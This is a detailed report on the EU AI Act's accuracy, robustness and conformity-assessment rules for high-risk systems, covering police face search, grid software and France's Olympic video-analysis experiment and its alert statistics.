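Article 15 is the closest the Act comes to a performance test. Providers must design a high-risk system to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it for as long as the system is in use. They must state the accuracy levels, and the metrics used to measure them, in the system's instructions. The article also requires the European Commission, the EU's executive, to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

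The Act requires high-risk systems to be robust, meaning as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when they interact with people or other systems. Backup equipment and fail-safe plans can provide some of this resilience. If a system keeps learning after sale, its provider must limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs become inputs for later operation.

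For cybersecurity, the system must withstand outsiders' attempts to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider's measures must prevent, detect and respond to poisoned data, poisoned models, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality and exploitation of model flaws. Most of these threats correspond to classes in NIST's taxonomy of attacks.

The article does not give an error rate, a test method or a sample size. According to Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, the Commission's instructions to the standards organisations define "accuracy" as the system's capability to perform the task it was designed for, rather than as the share of correct answers. In the technical documentation, the provider has to list and justify its metrics and give the expected accuracy both overall and for the relevant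 groups of people. The provider therefore chooses the metric, the test data and the pass mark, and has to defend those choices.

The result can depend on these choices. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues give the example of a skin cancer detector with an advertised accuracy of 99.8%. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a detector could score about as well by never reporting it. Similarly, a grid assistant that never recommended a switching action would be right on most evenings.

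It is reasonable for the Act not to specify an error rate, because EU product laws normally set the result a maker must achieve and leave the technical detail to standards, which are easier to update. No single error rate would suit a face search, an exam-marking program and a load forecast. But Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues doubt that the standards will specify error rates either. They expect the planned standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, to explain how to choose and measure metrics, and point out that European standards organisations usually avoid deciding how much harm is acceptable.

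### Internal control under Annex VI

Article 43 determines who carries out the assessment. Under internal control, the procedure in Annex VI, the provider does everything itself:

1. It checks that its quality management system meets Article 17, which covers matters such as design, testing, data management and the handling of incidents.
2. It examines the technical documentation and decides whether the system meets Articles 9 to 15.
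3. It checks that the way it developed the system, and its plan for monitoring the system after sale, match the documentation.

The provider then signs a declaration of conformity. Nobody outside the company has to see a test result before the system goes on sale. The provider must keep the documentation for ten years and give it to the authorities if they ask.

### Examination by a notified body under Annex VII

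Under the procedure in Annex VII, the provider applies to a notified body and submits its technical documentation and a description of its quality management system. The notified body assesses both, and it can obtain the data the provider used for training and testing. If the evidence is insufficient, the body can demand more tests, and if the provider's tests do not satisfy it, the body has to run its own. As a last resort, it can ask for access to the trained model and its parameters. Assessors elsewhere often have to negotiate for this kind of access.

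If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate, which lasts up to four years for a system on the Annex III list. Otherwise, it refuses the certificate and must give reasons. A provider whose training data caused the failure must retrain the system before applying again. After certification, the body periodically audits the provider's quality management system and can test the AI system again.

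Few systems on the Annex III list have to go through this:

| High-risk system | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Biometric, harmonised standards fully applied | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Biometric, standards missing or only partly applied | A notified body |
| Infrastructure, non-biometric policing and all other Annex III uses | The provider |
| Regulated product, or a safety component of one | Whoever the product law prescribes |

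The Commission can issue common specifications if standards are lacking, and these have the same effect in the assessment as harmonised standards. If a biometric system is meant for a police force, a public market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

A company that sells a tool for judging the reliability of evidence, or a safety system for a waterworks, can therefore approve its own product without outside review. The amended Act's new Annex XIV lists the kinds of system for which a notified body can seek designation. It has codes for regulated products, three biometric uses (remote identification, categorisation and emotion recognition) and various AI techniques, but none for infrastructure or non-biometric policing.

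### The CE marking and what happens after it

After either procedure, the provider adds the CE marking, which can be digital for software. If a notified body took part, its identification number follows the marking. Without a number, the marking on an Annex III system reflects only the provider's own conclusion that the system complies. Jacobs and colleagues point out that the marking does not protect the provider against liability claims, because a system can complete the procedure and still have a defect.

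A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. This can be hard to judge for software that changes every week. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) gives the example of a hospital system that sorts emergency patients by priority. During an outbreak, the provider retrains it overnight for about a month and adds new fairness constraints, while the hospital's own engineers make further changes. Accuracy remains stable and the provider insists that the system is the same, but many of the clinicians think it is a different one and want a full reassessment.

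Ferrario argues that a system stays the same only while its function, its performance commitments and how well it meets them stay the same. Taken literally, that would make even a simple improvement a new system, which goes further than the Act. His practical advice is more useful. He says providers should describe the intended purpose precisely enough for someone to test it. The provider of a grid assistant that retrains every month should also describe the retraining and its limits in the first assessment, because changes planned there do not count as substantial modifications. This gives providers a reason to describe future changes as broadly as they can. A customer who makes a substantial modification becomes the provider and takes over the provider's duties.

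Providers must also monitor their systems after sale and report serious incidents to the authorities. The monitoring must follow a plan included in the technical documentation. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for the plan, three months before the first duties apply. Market surveillance authorities can demand documents, order corrections and take a system off the market. Breaches of the high-risk rules can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

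### New dates and unfinished standards

The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation, which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For regulated products, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. European Union legislators explained in the preamble that the standards, national authorities and assessment arrangements were late.

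If a system is on the market before its category's new date, the Act applies to it only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

The amendment also links the Act to the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of products with digital elements. A high-risk AI system that falls under that law and meets its conditions counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15, but its accuracy and robustness need separate evidence. One condition is that the provider's declaration under the Cyber Resilience Act shows the level of protection that Article 15 requires, so the provider must still address attacks on the AI model itself.

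The standards have repeatedly fallen behind schedule. Slides published by the Council of the European Union show that in May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to deliver them by April 2025. The Commission later extended the deadline to August 2026. The first standard, EN 18286, came out in July 2026 and covers quality management systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as a clearer route to compliance with Article 17. Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, lists it as in force since 14 October 2026.

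The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission reviews each standard against the Act and, if satisfied, submits it for citation in the EU's Official Journal. Companies that follow the standard can claim a presumption of conformity only after it is cited. EN 18286 will support that presumption only for the provider's quality management system. The cybersecurity standard went out for public comment as a draft in May 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* gives 12 January 2027 as its planned publication date.

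These delays also affect who assesses biometric systems. If the standards are still incomplete in December 2027 and the Commission has issued no common specifications, providers cannot choose internal control, the procedure in which they assess their own systems.

That makes the supply of notified bodies important. In March 2026 the German testing company DEKRA (2026) announced that the Dutch Accreditation Council had accredited it for all three biometric uses, the first such accreditation under the Act. DEKRA described itself as "authorized" to conduct conformity assessments, but this overstates its status. An accredited body can act as a notified body under the Act only after a member state designates it and then notifies the Commission and the other member states. DEKRA did not report a designation in its announcement.

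The amendment is meant to speed up designation. A body that already assesses products such as lifts or medical devices can submit a single application under both the AI Act and the product law, if the product law allows it. Such a body may assess the AI in those products before it is designated under the Act if its existing notification shows that it meets certain requirements of the Act. It must apply for designation by 28 January 2028.

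### A trial of self-certification

*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* describes how three researchers in Graz, Austria, assessed their own emotion recognition software for RIOT, an art installation in which a camera reads a viewer's expression and the film changes in response. They had rebuilt the software because the original was no longer maintained. They assessed it with Fraunhofer's catalogue, improved it and assessed it again, covering two of the catalogue's six headings, reliability and fairness.

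The rebuilt original had to choose between four emotions and was right about 54% of the time. Its average confidence was only 27%, barely above the 25% that an even split between four answers would give. The published accuracy figures did not show this low confidence. The original data also contained no information about the age, sex or race of the people in the pictures, so nobody could check for bias.

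The researchers then built a larger network, added images and used software to label the people in them by group. The new version was right 68% of the time, above the study's pass mark of 60%, and its confidence rose to 79%. Accuracy was nearly 70% for Caucasian faces and 62% for African-American ones, a gap the researchers considered acceptable. It was 46% for people aged 70 and over and 55% for blurred images. The researchers accepted the result for older people because they could not find more pictures and because older people were not the installation's main audience. They concluded that the system met the catalogue's criteria for both headings.

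This is reasonable for an art installation. It also shows how much freedom a self-assessor has, since the system passed despite two results below the overall pass mark. The study counts the higher confidence as an improvement, but a model that is 79% confident and 68% correct is probably overconfident. The accuracy figures for the old and new versions also come from different sets of images, so their difference does not measure the improvement exactly.

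The trial could not establish that the system complies with the Act, because Fraunhofer's catalogue is not a harmonised standard, the researchers left four headings unexamined, and no outsider checked their work. Emotion recognition is also one of the biometric uses listed in Annex III, so a commercial provider would be legally required to use a notified body unless a full set of standards or common specifications existed. The trial's most useful finding was a weakness that testing exposed but that was not apparent from the documents. Under internal control, the provider is the only party certain to run such a test.

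### Objections to the Act's procedures

Jacobs and colleagues work for Germany's accreditation body, DAkkS, but published their criticism in July 2026 in their own names. They object mainly to the way the Act borrows procedures from product law. Legislators designed many of those procedures for products without AI, and in some of them the assessor examines a specimen or a single unit and never audits the maker's organisation. This works for a pressure valve, but a single inspection proves much less about a system that keeps learning or whose outputs nobody can fully explain. The assessor of such a system also needs to know how the maker will notice and correct a decline in performance.

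The borrowed procedures spare makers a second assessment of the same product and use assessors who already know the product and its dangers. Jacobs and colleagues themselves find the competence requirements for these assessors generally suitable for AI.

The EU has since dealt with much of the article's objection. When the journal accepted the article in March 2026, only a draft of the amendment existed. That draft added an audit of the quality management system but removed the separate examination of the technical documentation, and the article warned that some AI systems might then go untested. The final Article 43(3) requires both the audit and the examination, and adds surveillance after approval.

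Manufacturers may assess most custom-made medical devices without an outside body, even when an error could kill the patient. Article 6(1) therefore does not classify the AI in those devices as high-risk, so Articles 9 to 15 do not apply to it. Jacobs and colleagues think legislators probably did not intend this gap.

The objection to internal control is that the provider profits from a favourable result, sets its own pass mark and checks its quality management system only once, and no outside body carries out regular audits. Authorities can step in later, but they may not learn about a problem until it has harmed someone.

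The Act limits third-party assessment "at least in an initial phase" because, according to its preamble, outside certifiers had little experience with this kind of AI. Compulsory certification with too few competent bodies would have produced long queues or superficial reviews. The Commission can extend the Annex VII procedure to other uses on the list, taking account of how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

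The argument that too few bodies can carry out outside assessments was strong in 2024 and will weaken as more are accredited and designated. The case for outside assessment is strongest for systems that fail rarely but could do great damage, such as a control-room assistant for a power grid, because authorities cannot learn about their weaknesses from a series of small incidents.

### What the Act means for the grid assistant

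The vendor first has to decide whether its assistant is a safety component in the supply of electricity. It might argue that the software only makes the grid cheaper to run, which could be true of a load forecast that the company uses solely to buy electricity. But a bad switching recommendation can black out a city, including homes that need electric heating, so the exception for dangerous failures probably makes the assistant a safety component. The vendor might also invoke Article 6(3) because a human operator makes the final decision. This argument is weak if operators follow most of the recommendations, since the assistant then materially influences their decisions.

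If the assistant is high-risk, the vendor can assess it under internal control, without a notified body. The vendor must analyse foreseeable risks, which surely include heatwaves, and show that the assistant's data suits the region's grid. The assistant must keep logs, and operators must be able to override and stop it. The design must also account for automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

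The instructions must state the assistant's accuracy and the known circumstances that could reduce it. A vendor that knew its assistant under-forecast by 11% on the hottest days, as in the earlier example, could not lawfully advertise only the 1.8% average error. However, no rule requires the hot-weather test, and a less thorough vendor might never run it.

If the assistant uses another company's language model, the two companies need a written agreement on the information and technical access the vendor needs to comply. National authorities supervise the assistant even if the vendor also developed the model. Under the 2026 amendment, the Commission's AI Office supervises most other systems built on a provider's own general-purpose model.

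A vendor that first sells its assistant after 2 December 2027 must complete all of this beforehand. If a private grid company installs the same assistant a month before that date, the company can run it for years without any assessment under the Act, as long as the design does not change significantly.

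## EU rules when the user is a police force or an infrastructure operator

The AI Act's duties depend partly on who uses a system. A police force needs permissions that no private company needs, but most of the evidence about its systems is not public. Operators of power and water networks have fewer duties under the Act, but they face security audits under a separate law, the NIS2 Directive. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks every change in the text, shows that the July 2026 amendment reworked the rules for infrastructure but barely changed the police exceptions.

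### National security

Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever type of organisation uses them. A face search system that a police unit uses only to find foreign spies is outside the Act. If the unit's detectives also use it to find burglars, its purpose is no longer exclusive, and the exclusion does not cover the burglary searches.

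The Act does not define national security, and the EU treaties leave the subject to the member states, so governments have some room to stretch the term. In *La Quadrature du Net*, a 2020 ruling on phone and internet records, the EU's Court of Justice held that a government cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security. But a court can apply that principle only if someone brings a case, and a system excluded from the Act need not appear in any of its registers.

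### Buying a face search

Suppose a police force orders a newly developed face search system from a private vendor in 2028. If the vendor does not assess the system itself under the harmonised standards, Article 43(1) requires a market surveillance authority to assess it instead of a commercial notified body. The same rule applies when the customer is an immigration or asylum authority.

Under Article 74(8), each member state must give this role to its data protection authority or to another body that meets the same legal conditions, including independence. The authority also supervises the system after the sale. The European Data Protection Supervisor does both jobs for EU agencies, such as the border agency Frontex.

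A public authority has less reason than a commercial certifier to please the vendor, and it can handle confidential police material more easily. However, it may later have to investigate a product it approved, and finding a serious fault would mean admitting its own mistake. Data protection authorities also tend to know more about law than about measuring false positives. The Act requires member states to give them permanent staff with an in-depth understanding of AI, but each state judges its own compliance.

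As a market supervisor, an authority with the right staff can demand the vendor's documentation and its training and test data. If these are not enough to assess the product, it can also obtain the source code.

A police force that develops its own face search system takes on the provider's duties. The system's technical documentation stays on police premises, and only authority staff with the right security clearance may read it. The force must give them access or a copy as soon as they ask.

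### The impact assessment and the closed register

The force must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27 before it first uses the face search. The assessment must describe how the force will use the software, how often and for how long, which groups of people this could affect, and what specific harm they could suffer. It must also set out who will oversee the system and how people can complain.

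Article 27 does not explicitly require an estimate of how many innocent people the software will flag. The 2026 amendment lets a police force refer to parts of its data protection impact assessment instead of repeating them. The force sends the results to the market surveillance authority, but it does not have to wait for approval or publish anything.

The vendor must also register the product in an EU database, and the force must register its use. The force may not use a product that is missing from the database. Under Article 49(4), entries for biometric, law enforcement and migration systems used by police and border authorities go in a non-public section, which only the Commission and the Article 74(8) authorities can access. Entries for most other high-risk systems are public.

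The police entries are also shorter, because they leave out the description of the system's inputs and operating logic, the notified body's certificate and the summaries of the impact assessments. A supervisor must request these, and a journalist cannot use the database to find out which police forces have bought which face search systems.

### Searching stored photographs

In the example, an officer has a still from a shop camera and wants to identify the person in it. When police use this kind of software for a targeted search for someone suspected or convicted of a crime, Article 26(10) requires them to request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. The request goes to a court, or to an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and open to judicial review.

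But the police need no authorisation under the article when they first try to find out who a possible suspect is, as long as they rely on facts that others can check and that connect directly to the crime. A still of someone stealing from the shop is such a fact, so the example search is exempt. The police would need authorisation if they already knew the suspect's name and wanted to run his face through a week of recordings from railway stations. The exemption therefore covers the use for which this report's face search was bought.

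Two other limits apply to every search. Each search must be linked to a crime, a criminal proceeding, a genuine threat of a crime or a specific missing person, so the police cannot simply identify everyone at a peaceful demonstration. They also may not make a decision with adverse legal effects, such as an arrest, based solely on the software's output. The Act does not specify how much other evidence they need. An officer who compares the two photographs and agrees with the software adds little evidence, since people whom the software confuses often look alike to humans too.

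The force must record each search in the case file, show the record on request to the authorities that supervise it, and send them annual reports. It may withhold "sensitive operational data", defined as data whose disclosure could jeopardise criminal proceedings. The same exception limits what the force must tell the vendor about failures, so a vendor might never learn that its software contributed to a wrongful arrest. The definition is fairly narrow and should rarely cover a closed case, but the police are the first to decide what it covers.

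### Live recognition in public places

Article 5 of the AI Act bans the police from using live face recognition in publicly accessible places, with three exceptions. They may use it to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack. They may also use it to look for suspects in 16 categories of crime, including murder, armed robbery and environmental crime, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years. The ban does not cover software that detects situations without identifying anyone, such as the video analysis France has used at public events.

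The exceptions apply only in countries that have passed a law to allow them, and a country may set stricter limits. Even then, the police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a specific person they are looking for.

| | Live recognition | Search of stored images |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Banned unless national law allows an exception | Allowed within limits, which national law may tighten |
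| Authorisation | Needed for every use | Needed for targeted searches, but not for a first identification |
| Latest time to ask | Beforehand, or within 24 hours if urgent | Within 48 hours |
| Report to supervisors | After each use | Once a year |
| Published figures | Annual EU report | None required by the Act |

The court or independent authority must decide whether the use is necessary and proportionate, and limit its duration, area and targets. It must also consider how likely the system is to harm the rights of everyone concerned, which is hard to do without an error rate. If cameras scan 50,000 people at a station and wrongly match one in 10,000, the police will get about five false matches. A judge could ask for this calculation, but no rule requires the police to include it in the request.

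The ban has applied since February 2025. Article 5 requires an impact assessment under Article 27 for any exception, but Article 27 itself applies only from December 2027.

### Using a system before its assessment is complete

Article 46 allows a market surveillance authority to authorise a high-risk system for service before its conformity assessment is finished. It may do so only for exceptional reasons, such as public security or the protection of life or key infrastructure. The authorisation lasts for a limited period while the assessment continues.

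In an urgent case, police and civil protection authorities can start using a system before they have authorisation and request it during or after the use. They must make the request "without undue delay", but Article 46 sets no limit in hours. If authorisation is refused, they must stop immediately and discard the results. Discarding the results does not undo an arrest or erase what officers have already learned, such as a suspect's name.

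The derogation suspends the assessment procedure but not the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy and robustness. Before granting the authorisation, the authority must still conclude that the system meets those requirements, but it has less time and probably less evidence than in a full assessment. It then informs the Commission and the other member states, which have 15 days to object, and the Commission can have an unjustified authorisation withdrawn. This review can limit a force's use of a product over several months, but it comes too late to affect a search that takes an afternoon.

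Grid operators can also use the derogation, for example after a storm destroys a control room, but they cannot start using the system until the authority agrees. They need the derogation less, because their vendors do not have to wait for a notified body.

### Which infrastructure systems count

How the rules apply to an infrastructure system depends almost entirely on whether it is a safety component. Since the 2026 amendment, that term generally excludes software used only for efficiency or convenience. The original preamble gives water-pressure monitors as an example of a safety component and excludes components used only for cybersecurity.

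| System | Likely status |
|---|---|
| Monitor that warns of dangerous water pressure | High-risk |
| Assistant that recommends switching actions on a power grid | Probably high-risk, because a mistake could black out homes |
| Load forecast used only to buy electricity | Not high-risk |
| Software used only to detect cyberattacks | Not high-risk |
| Safety system on a train | Left mainly to EU rail law |

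The definition in Article 3(14) includes components whose failure endangers property, but Article 6(1b), the exception that brings efficiency software back into the high-risk category, mentions only health and safety. A program that schedules transformer loads to save money therefore appears to fall outside the category if it could burn out a transformer but not hurt anyone.

Providers register high-risk infrastructure systems with national authorities instead of in the EU database. Article 49(5) gives no reason, but a public list of the software in each control room would help an attacker choose targets. National registration also fits how countries supervise their own power and water networks. But an authority in one country cannot simply look up whether a neighbouring country's grid uses the same system, even though a blackout can cross the border.

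Article 27 also exempts infrastructure systems from the fundamental rights impact assessment, again without giving a reason. The likely reason is that these systems do not judge individuals and mostly endanger people through physical failures, which the vendor must already analyse under Article 9. This reasoning works well enough for software that forecasts electricity demand, but less well for software that recommends which districts to disconnect during a shortage. A power cut is more dangerous for people who depend on medical equipment at home, and the Act does not require the operator to write down how it will protect them.

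### What a NIS2 audit adds

The NIS2 Directive, Directive (EU) 2022/2555, covers the cybersecurity of organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and drinking water. Member states had to write it into national law by October 2024. It classes most large operators in these sectors as essential entities, which authorities can inspect without waiting for an incident.

An authority can carry out regular or targeted audits of an operator's security, or have an independent body do so. It can also order an extra audit after a serious incident, scan the operator's systems for weaknesses and demand evidence that its security policies work. The operator normally pays for a targeted audit by an independent body.

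The auditor examines the operator's security measures, including access controls, backups, incident handling and supplier security. For the grid assistant, the auditor might ask who can change the model, how the vendor's engineers log in, and whether an attacker could reach the circuit breakers through the assistant's computer. The authority can then issue binding instructions. National law must set the maximum fine for essential entities at no less than €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

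This gives the operator an outside examination that the AI Act does not require for the assistant. But the directive has no separate test for AI, and an auditor who finds no problems with password security has no reason to check the forecast. Neither law requires an independent assessor to look for the assistant's large errors on very hot days before a heatwave occurs.

NIS2 does not apply to public bodies that work in law enforcement, so the computers that hold a police face database are exempt from these audits unless national law requires them.

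### Systems already in use

Article 111's exemption for high-risk systems that predate the rules also covers later copies of the same model. According to the amendment's preamble, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the date of the first unit determines whether the whole type and model is exempt. If a vendor sells one grid assistant in November 2027, it can sell the same model to another private operator in 2031 without a conformity assessment.

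The preamble requires the design to remain "unchanged", but Article 111 itself requires a new assessment only after "significant changes". The difference matters for software that receives monthly updates, and the vendor will usually be the first to decide which changes are significant.

A police force that buys an existing model in late 2027 could use it without an assessment under the Act for more than two and a half years, until the deadline for public authorities on 2 August 2030. Article 111 covers users as well as vendors, so the force also appears to be exempt until then from the authorisation rule for stored-image searches, unless the design changes significantly. EU data protection law for the police and the ban on live recognition still apply.

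The deadline is slightly later for AI components of large EU databases for borders and policing, such as the Schengen Information System. Components that enter service before 2 August 2027 must comply by the end of 2030.

A water company's deadline may depend on who owns it. A utility run as a city department is probably a public authority and has to comply by 2030, while a private company could keep using the same software indefinitely without complying.

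### Where the AI Office has no say

The AI Office has exclusive power over systems built on a provider's own general-purpose model, but Article 75 excludes all the infrastructure systems in Annex III, including the grid assistant. National authorities also supervise organisations, such as police forces, that only use another company's system.

The exception for the police is badly drafted. It covers systems "provided by" law enforcement authorities if they fall under Article 74(6), but that paragraph concerns only banks and other financial institutions. Read literally, the exception applies to no police systems. Legislators may have meant Article 74(8).

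Even the intended exception would not clearly cover a private vendor that sells the police a face-search tool built on its own general-purpose model. If that tool needs an outside assessment, Article 43(1) assigns the assessment to the national authority, while Article 75(1e) makes the AI Office responsible. Neither provision states which takes priority. Few face-search tools are built this way today, but a vendor of one would need to know which body to apply to.

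### The dispute over the exceptions

In its *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework*, the civil-liberties group Statewatch advises Britain not to copy the Act, describing the Act's safeguards as "at best vague and at worst circumventable in a myriad of situations". The submission does not specify those situations, but the exemption for initial identification and the power to start urgent use before requesting authorisation are good candidates.

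Statewatch also argues that no legal framework could make police use of biometric technology safe enough, and wants live recognition banned. Two EU bodies, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, called for a general ban on recognising people automatically in public spaces in June 2021, while the Act was still a draft. The Board consists mainly of the national data protection authorities, which the Act now makes the first choice to assess and supervise these systems.

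The Act reflects governments' arguments for speed and secrecy. Article 5 lets police start using live recognition before a judge approves it in emergencies where waiting could lead to a death, such as a kidnapping. Article 78 requires confidentiality to protect criminal proceedings, inspections, trade secrets and national security. Suspects could avoid the cameras if they knew where and when the police were using live recognition.

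The case for speed is convincing for a single search, where a few hours can matter, but much weaker for skipping a product's assessment. A police force knows years in advance that it will sometimes need to find a kidnapped child, so it can buy an assessed system beforehand. Article 46 makes more sense for a new tool that nobody could have ordered earlier.

Secrecy is justified for case files and perhaps for the locations of cameras. But a suspect probably could not exploit a published false positive identification rate, or the fact that a force owns a certain product. The Act could have kept operational details secret and made the rest of the register public.

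If governments do allow these technologies, Statewatch wants an independent body that can refuse requests and publishes how many it receives and how it decides them. The Act comes fairly close to this for live recognition, since the Commission must publish annual reports based on national figures. The Act has no such requirement for searches of stored images, and most first identifications involve no request that could be counted.

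Article 77 gives outsiders one way to get a high-risk system tested. A public body that protects fundamental rights, such as an equality authority, can obtain documents about the system through the market surveillance authority. If it cannot tell from the documents whether someone has broken the law, it can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test. The test could show whether a face search misidentifies one ethnic group more often than another, without revealing any investigation. But the equality authority first has to find out that the police use the software, and it cannot look that up in the register.

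## France's state-certified video analysis for public events

A year before the EU adopted the AI Act, France passed its own rules for police software that analyses camera footage. Article 10 of the law of 19 May 2023 on the 2024 Olympic Games allowed an experiment in which software analysed live footage and alerted staff to predefined events, such as a crowd surge or an abandoned bag. The software needed a certificate of conformity, and a committee, the Comité d'évaluation, had to evaluate the results. Its report, *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), lets readers compare what officials checked in advance with what happened in stations and streets.

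Article 10 banned face recognition and all other biometric identification, so police could not have used the experiment for the face search in the example. The experiment also did not cover power grids.

### Eight events and six conditions

French cities including Nice and Marseille had bought video-analysis software before 2023. CNIL, the data protection authority, said in July 2022 that police needed a specific law to use it in public places. Article 10 provided one, but only for sports, recreational and cultural events at particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people, along with their surroundings and the public transport that served them.

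An implementing decree of 28 August 2023 listed what the software could look for: abandoned objects, weapons, people or vehicles going the wrong way, entry into a forbidden zone, a person on the ground after a fall, crowd surges, excessive crowd density and fires. The software was allowed only to draw attention to an event. Nobody could use it to trace the owner of an abandoned bag, for example, or base a decision about an individual on an alert alone.

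The technical conditions resemble the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems:

1. The training, validation and test data had to be relevant, adequate and representative.
2. The software had to log its alerts automatically.
3. It had to allow human control and come with a system for managing risks such as bias and misuse.
4. There had to be a clear way to stop it at any moment.
5. It had to pass through a test phase in conditions similar to those of its authorised use, with a validation report.
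6. An outside supplier had to provide full technical documentation, guarantee its competence and support, and declare its interests over the previous five years.

The government then excluded drone footage from the experiment because the technology was not mature enough. It also excluded software that keeps learning while in use, so the deployed software was the same as the version tested in the laboratory, apart from some supplier updates. This removes a common reason for certificates to go out of date.

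### The certificate and the tests behind it

The certificate of conformity appears in the same paragraph of Article 10 as these conditions. The August 2023 decree designates the authority that issues the certificate, according to a table of implementing measures from the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. The decree came with a data protection impact assessment, which had to describe the software's expected benefit, its risks and the measures to reduce them.

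Most of the conditions concern documents, procedures and built-in functions. The state measured the products' detection performance during procurement. The national testing laboratory, LNE, tested five competing products in two rounds. It used images that the Interior Ministry had prepared and a test framework that officials had discussed with CNIL's staff. The national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, then examined the products' security.

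These tests ranked the bidders against each other, and the best of five products may still be poor. Technical quality counted for 60% of the score and price for 40%. Measured performance made up 36.67% of the technical mark, or only about 22% of the total. Bidders had to detect intrusions, crowd surges and abnormal density, while detecting abandoned objects, weapons, fallen people and fires was optional. Wintics, which won the contracts for the Paris region and public transport, concedes that its software was poor at detecting fallen people and says this was known when the state awarded the contract. The ministry still thought it was worth trying.

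The Interior Ministry prepared the test images, bought the software and supervised the calibration of the cameras. The Paris police were among the main users. This made the ministry a second party in the testing, with an interest as the buyer. LNE's involvement made the testing more independent, but the laboratory did not choose the images.

### Permission for each event

Each deployment needed authorisation from the prefect, the state's local representative, who had to check that it was proportionate. The authorisation specified the area, how the organisers would inform the public, and the duration, which could not exceed one month. In Paris this power belongs to the prefect of police, who also heads one of the forces that used the software.

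The Constitutional Council, France's constitutional court, upheld Article 10 on the condition that prefects end an authorisation immediately when the reasons for it no longer apply (Conseil constitutionnel, *Loi relative aux jeux Olympiques et Paralympiques de 2024*, 2023). The law had allowed prefects to do this but had not required it. The Council's reasons for upholding the article included the restriction to particular events, the limited duration and the ban on face recognition.

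CNIL gave an opinion on the decree. Before each use, it received the user's commitment to comply with the law. It also received the prefect's authorisation, but did not make that decision itself. Calibration with live cameras did not require the prefect's authorisation.

### How the committee counted alerts

The committee had an independent chair and included members of parliament and experts in data protection, technology and civil liberties. The software's users sat in a separate group and supplied most of the figures. Between 19 April and the end of December 2024, they ran the software at 33 events, in up to about 70 places and on about 800 cameras. The Paris police, the national railway SNCF and the Paris transport operator RATP all used Wintics's software. Only the city of Cannes tried Videtics's rival product, and nobody used the third winning supplier's.

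A member of staff looked at the footage after each alert and judged whether the alert was correct. This could be difficult. An alert about a maintenance worker on the tracks correctly reports a person in a forbidden zone, but it is useless. A suitcase may look abandoned because its owner is standing just outside the picture. Each operator set its own criteria, so the operators' results are only roughly comparable.

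The table shows the share of alerts that were wrong, which is not the same as a false positive identification rate.

| Event | Operator and period | Alerts | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden zone | RATP, Olympics | 1,546 | 324 | 21% |
| Forbidden zone | SNCF, six events | 893 | 233 | 26% |
| Crowd density | RATP, Olympics | 346 | 41 | 12% |
| Crowd density | Paris police, Paralympics | 401 | 42 | 10% |
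| Wrong direction | Paris police, Paralympics | 21 | 0 | 0% |
| Crowd surge | Paris police, Paralympics | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Abandoned object | RATP, Olympics | 193 | 151 | 78% |
| Abandoned object | SNCF, six events | 629 | 423 | 67% |
| Fire | Paris police, Paralympics | 7 | 3 | 43% |

The good results for crowds are weaker evidence than they look, because operators often set the thresholds high to spare their staff too many alerts. Some, for example, asked for an alert only above five people per square metre. RATP set the speed threshold for crowd surges so high that it received no alerts during the Olympics.

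SNCF also reported that over 80% of its 989 alerts during the Olympics were correct, which is hard to reconcile with its other figures. Even if all 660 of its correct forbidden-zone alerts had come during the Olympics, adding its 102 correct object alerts and five correct crowd alerts would give only 767, or 78%. Of the 102 correct object alerts, 81 were for cleaning equipment.

The Paris police dropped fall detection after calibration because the software confused people with objects of similar size. In Cannes, it identified the pavement as a person on the ground. Only Cannes tested weapon detection. At the film festival in May 2024, the software flagged outstretched arms and people scratching their noses, and missed some of the police officers' guns. It improved later in the year, when it detected soldiers' rifles at the Christmas market. It also led officers to a blunt katana won at a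 funfair stall.

At the festival, 17 cameras produced 37,194 alerts in 13 days. That is about two a minute, day and night, for the one officer on duty. Officers dealt with 25,639 of them, and none required anyone to go to the scene.

Hardly anyone measured how many events the software missed. Doing so requires people to watch the same footage, or to stage events and see whether an alert follows. The committee wanted staff to stage events by leaving bags and walking into forbidden zones. SNCF compared the alerts with its own incident records and found no missed event that the software should have caught. When the committee visited a site at Vaires-sur-Marne, east of Paris, the software had detected two police patrols, but nobody had checked whether it had missed any others. The police checked after the committee asked and found that there had been only two.

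### What the laboratory could not show

The Comité d'évaluation found that results in the field generally differed from those in the laboratory. One reason is that a camera flattens a three-dimensional platform into a two-dimensional picture, in which the head and chest of someone standing safely near the edge can appear to be over the track. How often this happens depends on the camera's height and angle, so it is hard to predict from tests on other cameras' footage.

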